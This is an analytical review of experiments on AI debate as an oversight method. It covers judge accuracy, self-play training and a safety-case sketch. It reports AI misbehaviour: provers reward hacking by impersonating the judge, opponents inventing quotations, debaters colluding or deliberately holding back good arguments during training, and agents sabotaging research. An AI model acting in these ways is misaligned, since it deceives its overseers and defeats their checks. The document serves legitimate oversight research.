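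Also, neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so we can't tell from these results whether each condition matters separately. Testing that would require a much better opponent with a judge who did not check, or a careful judge with an opponent no better than the judge. The task could also explain the difference in outcomes, since both logic pairings succeeded and both failures were on code.

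Changing one part of a single pairing gives better evidence. Elasky and colleagues reused the transcripts from the first code pairing but replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Because the transcripts were identical, the difference must come from the judge, and it is in the direction the first condition predicts.

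To apply that condition elsewhere, a developer would need a set of solutions already known to be right or wrong, to measure whether the opponent judges them better than the judge does. Competition problems come with tests that check solutions. For a fitness certificate, the employer would need past cases that physicians had settled, and would have to hope that new cases were similar. The second condition is harder still to meet with a closed file, because the judge cannot look up the disputed page.

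### Judges who start with a mistaken belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters argued from what the model had learned in training, and nobody received a private text. The judges were people without expertise in the field, or other language models. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had used a similar before-and-after design, with AI systems that could cite reference sources.

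Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After consultancy, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. Among the language models, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that was not quite significant. Most other tests with model judges found no gain comparable to the human one.

The human result is encouraging, but the 16-point rise makes it look more conclusive than it is. The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief, and the debate group started below 50%. If that group had guessed at random after the debate, it would on average have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the observed gain. The 507 human judges were also split across five experiments, with about 100 in each, so the difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.75% after consultancy could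 easily be chance.

Combining the votes of several people, with more weight given to confident members, raised accuracy from 45.83% to 65.28%. Larger groups of language models did not improve significantly. In groups of copies of the same model, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect minorities, even when the correct minority had been more confident.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight and doubtful for oversight by weaker models. But their model judges often started at around 85%, which left less room for improvement. The judges in this study also had no verified quotations, so they had to decide which of two fluent accounts sounded right. Khan and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty, noting that much of what a strong model knows comes from training and has no source it can easily cite. A human judge may notice that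 one account is more coherent, but neither debater can show where a claim came from.

### The missing experiment

In all these studies, the two debaters had the same material. A limited search found no experiment that gave one debater evidence the other lacked, although the theory predicts the most serious failures in that situation. The search also found no test of Kovařík and Carey's suggested extension to partly informed debaters.

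Consultancy is the nearest approximation to a debate with an opponent who knows nothing about the file, because such an opponent may have little to add to the judge's own questions. In the human experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges were 74% accurate with consultancy and 84% accurate with debate, so accuracy with an uninformed opponent would fall between the two. It could also be lower than 74% if judges took the opponent's silence for agreement.

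Debates in which the honest side overlooked the decisive quotation give another hint, because a judge cannot tell a debater who missed the quotation from one who never received it. Such oversights contributed to about half of the debates that judges got wrong in one QuALITY study and two-thirds in the other. These figures do not show how often judges err when the quotation is missing, because nobody counted the debates in which the honest side missed it and still won.

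The experiment would be easy to set up with existing materials. One debater would receive the whole story and the other a copy without the decisive passage, and the better-informed debater would defend the wrong answer half the time. Only some judges would know who had the full copy, to test whether people can place the burden of proof where it should fall under Shin's model.

An experiment that withheld the passage from the opponent would need more judgements than most of these studies collected. If withholding it lowered accuracy from 84% to 74%, about 260 debates in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Removing a random half of the story instead would leave the opponent with the passage about half the time, so the expected drop would be only five points. Each condition would then need about 950 debates, roughly the total number of judgements in Khan and colleagues'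 main human test.

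## Training both debaters from one model

The usual way to keep debaters equal is to train one model to play both sides. The prover and the opponent then share weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. This gives them the same general knowledge and largely the same skills, but not the same information about a particular case.

### What the same weights leave unequal

Many language models reason in private before they answer, so the opponent in the fitness case would not see the reasoning that led the prover to leave out the neurologist's letter. The prover may also have had a different prompt, or tools such as a search of the clinic's archive, whose results the opponent never sees. It also has information about how it reached its answer, such as whether it read all 900 pages or stopped at page 200.

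An opponent with the same weights can partly make up for this by considering what it would have done in the prover's place. If it might have left out an awkward letter, it can suggest that the judge ask for the neurology records. But it can only infer what such a prover tends to do, so it can't reconstruct a search result it never received or a random choice, such as the two secret primes in the factoring example.

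Developers could show the opponent the prover's private reasoning, as Irving suggested for prover-estimator debate. That would probably change the reasoning, because a prover that loses whenever the opponent quotes its thoughts is under pressure to leave out incriminating ones.

Debaters that share weights also share blind spots. If the model is wrong about a drug interaction, the opponent will agree with the prover's false statement about it. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, participants raised the related worry that an opponent from the same model family as the judge might miss the same errors as the judge. They proposed testing models from different families. Debaters from different families might catch more mistakes, but they would no longer be evenly matched.

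### One Gemini model in two roles

Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2024 Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used QuALITY questions with two possible answers and made debaters defend the wrong one half the time. Their result showed that training debaters could help a judge choose between two given answers, but it did not show whether the training would lead the model to give better answers of its own.

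Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the second question. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model earns reward when an AI judge approves its answers. As training goes on, the model gets better at exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether an opponent would prevent it. Their debates were about competition-style mathematics problems:

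1. The prover, which they call the generator, reasons in private and then writes out a solution with a final answer.
2. The opponent, or critic, reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The prover's reward is the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the opponent's is 1 − *r*. If six votes go to the prover, it receives 0.75 and the opponent 0.25.

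A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and was trained on both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The true answers were used only to measure the results, except in the comparison run at the bottom of the table.

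| Source of the prover's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reads the solution | 72.6% | 3 |
| The judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| The true answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. It also kept the prover's accuracy close to its peak as training continued, whereas without an opponent accuracy fell after the peak even as reward kept rising. This stability is the more useful result, because a developer who has no true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

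By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the solutions from the prover without an opponent contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The prover that faced an opponent still took shortcuts, but it did not learn this impersonation.

The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than the later difference because it comes from only a handful of runs. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Slower training may also explain part of the delay in reward hacking. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

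Hidden reasoning probably mattered little in this experiment. A written solution contains most of what an opponent needs to check it, and the opponent can also solve the problem itself. The prover has no private evidence like a neurologist's letter that only it has read.

It is also unclear whether the opponent has to learn alongside the prover. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed opponent was no better than none. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with self play best of n optimization* that improving the prover against a fixed opponent worked about as well as improving both sides. They tested coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and approximated training by generating several drafts and keeping the best. This method can only select strategies the model already uses occasionally, so it may miss what an opponent could learn over a long training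 run. If a fixed opponent is enough, it will matter less whether the two sides stay equal throughout training.

### An opponent that learns to mislead

Kenton and colleagues added the word limits because, in preliminary runs without them, the opponent's critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, as the judge was swayed by length. With a perfect judge, an honest opponent would win only when the solution was wrong, or about a quarter of the time once the prover was right on three-quarters of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Limits of up to 150 words were enough here, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error.

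Even with a limit, the opponent learned to object to nearly everything. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that affected the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned it nothing. By then it behaved the same way whichever prompt it had. The judge learns very little from such an opponent's objection until checking it.

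The opponent behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It invented quotations from the prover's solution and falsely accused the prover of misreading the question. When the prover was given a rebuttal, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge had been without one. A quotation checker like the one Khan and colleagues used would also catch invented quotations, though not a false charge of misreading.

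Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different outcome. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the prover's accuracy rose, but the opponent learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of the problems at the start, and Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). The easy problems may have encouraged the spurious objections, because when nearly every solution is correct, an opponent has to attack correct ones to win often.

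A prover can become more accurate even while the opponent misleads the judge. Suppose the opponent attacks every solution, and the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The prover is still three times as likely to be rewarded for a correct solution as for a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions. But this judge rejects 70% of correct solutions, so an employer should not rely on its verdicts to decide which certificates to accept.

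An opponent may also know the truth but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained an opponent separately, using the true answers and solutions from a fixed prover. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. In an earlier study, from 2024, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own faulty logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. In these cases, giving the opponent more knowledge would not have changed the result.

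### The safety case for debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is about an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It sends out a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The sketch makes four claims:

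1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well. More exactly, it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

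Using one model for both sides helps with part of the first claim. Buhl and colleagues require that an opponent can keep up with the prover using at most a polynomial factor more computing power. Two copies of one model at least start with the same abilities. But equal debaters can still settle into playing poorly, as they did in Guan and Hou's small-scale tests, and a system might deliberately avoid its best moves.

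The second claim requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments cannot defeat. Equality between the debaters doesn't help with this, because neither can find the flaw. Buhl and colleagues also point out that prover-estimator debate does not penalize a prover for changing what a word means between parts of an argument. An opponent with the same weights might notice the change, but a judge who rules on only one small part of the argument would not see it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination. The second claim also depends on the reliability of the people whose judgement decides the debates, which sharing weights doesn't improve.

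For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose to hold a debate on every answer and action, and to retrain the system at regular intervals. Developers would use the finished paper only if it passed several separate debates. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, its chance of passing three would be 0.1%. But every debate would use the same model and similar judges. If the same errors went undetected in every debate, a false paper that passed one would pass the others too, and its chance of passing all three would still be 10%.

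For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows in a single run. If the agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1%, about ten will be bad, which is too few for a plan that needs 50. This argument is no longer reliable if several runs can contribute to one plan. Resetting the datacentre prevents one run from leaving messages for another, but Buhl and colleagues warn that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, since each can predict what the others will do. Using one model for both debaters increases this risk.

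Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety argument along these lines with the techniques available in 2025. The largest gap they identify is that no one knows how to show that a system isn't deliberately holding back during training.

### Debaters that decline to expose each other

Training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs, so zero-sum rewards may not prevent collusion, even though an opponent who keeps quiet about a seizure gives up reward. The method of Kenton and colleagues picks one turn of a debate, generates several possible responses to the same exchange, and adjusts the model towards those that receive more reward.

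Suppose the opponent exposes a certain kind of lie once in 1,000 responses, and training samples eight responses at a time. In about one debate in 125, at least one of the eight will expose the lie and earn extra reward, so training can reinforce that response. If the opponent never exposes the lie, the model has no example to learn from.

Buhl and colleagues say a system is exploration hacking when it avoids a well-rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. One of their examples is a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them.

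Debaters trained from one model can more easily coordinate to leave flaws unmentioned. If the model has come to favour sabotage, it may favour it in both roles, and the copy playing the opponent can recognise the prover's sabotage and say nothing. The copies need no secret signal if each avoids mentioning such flaws. An opponent trained separately might not share the aim, but it might also have less information about how the prover works.

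Buhl and colleagues list several ways to detect exploration hacking, but none is yet reliable. One is to freeze the prover and train the opponent further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, they take this as evidence that it had not been holding back, since a prover that plays well should withstand a better opponent. The test requires separate weights for the two sides, at least temporarily. It could also give false reassurance if the opponent starts as a copy of the prover and fails to explore the same arguments the prover avoids. Another method is to generate many answers with a more trusted model, keep the best, and check whether the system earns less reward than that model does.

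In the safety case, an AI system trained to imitate human judges decides most debates. Buhl and colleagues warn that this judge might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues instructed the prover to give wrong answers, and in some runs also told the opponent to mislead the judge. The prover soon learned to ignore its instruction because correct solutions earned more reward, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is encouraging for cases where a model merely follows a bad prompt. But these models were not trying to protect a hidden aim from training, and Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively mild test.

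### When judges make the same mistake every time

Suppose the judges are employers who wrongly believe that a seizure brought on by lack of sleep has no bearing on work at heights. Both debaters know the medical facts and what employers believe. A prover who certifies the employee as fit for this work wins even if the opponent quotes the neurologist's letter, so training teaches the model to give the answer that employers expect. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over many debates, but training rewards an error every time judges repeat it.

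Such errors can do damage even if they are rare, because debaters choose which claims to argue about. Suppose judges are wrong about 1% of claims, and a dishonest prover can build its case around any of 100 claims. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that judges are wrong about at least one of them. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that judges have to be reliable on the claims a debater could steer towards, not just on average.

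Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far style alone can move human judges. Two AI debaters with the same detective story accused different suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or a claim placed early to anchor the judge's view. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The techniques, which honest and dishonest sides used equally often, moved judgements towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

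Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had moved at least one AI judge in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacies or explained the jargon. An opponent trained to respond might have reduced the effect, or might have learned the same techniques. The debates came from only four stories, and the effect was not statistically significant for any single technique.

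Letting judges do their own research may not help. In the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after looking into them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest using juries instead of single judges. If seven judges each err independently 30% of the time, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. But if they all share the same mistaken belief, the majority is wrong as often as any one judge, so adding judges doesn't help.

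Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven language models, which discussed each debate after reading it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The mixed panels varied in both their models and their assigned personas, so the result doesn't show which kind of diversity helped. A developer who uses one model for both debaters to make them equal still has reason to use several models for an independent jury.

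A change to the protocol might also help. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses ways to strengthen debate against systematic human errors, but presents them as likely to succeed only in part. Buhl and colleagues mention the option of letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. An honest opponent that shares the prover's knowledge of human judges would know which claims to block. But a dishonest debater could use the same power to keep the judge from ever ruling on the seizure.
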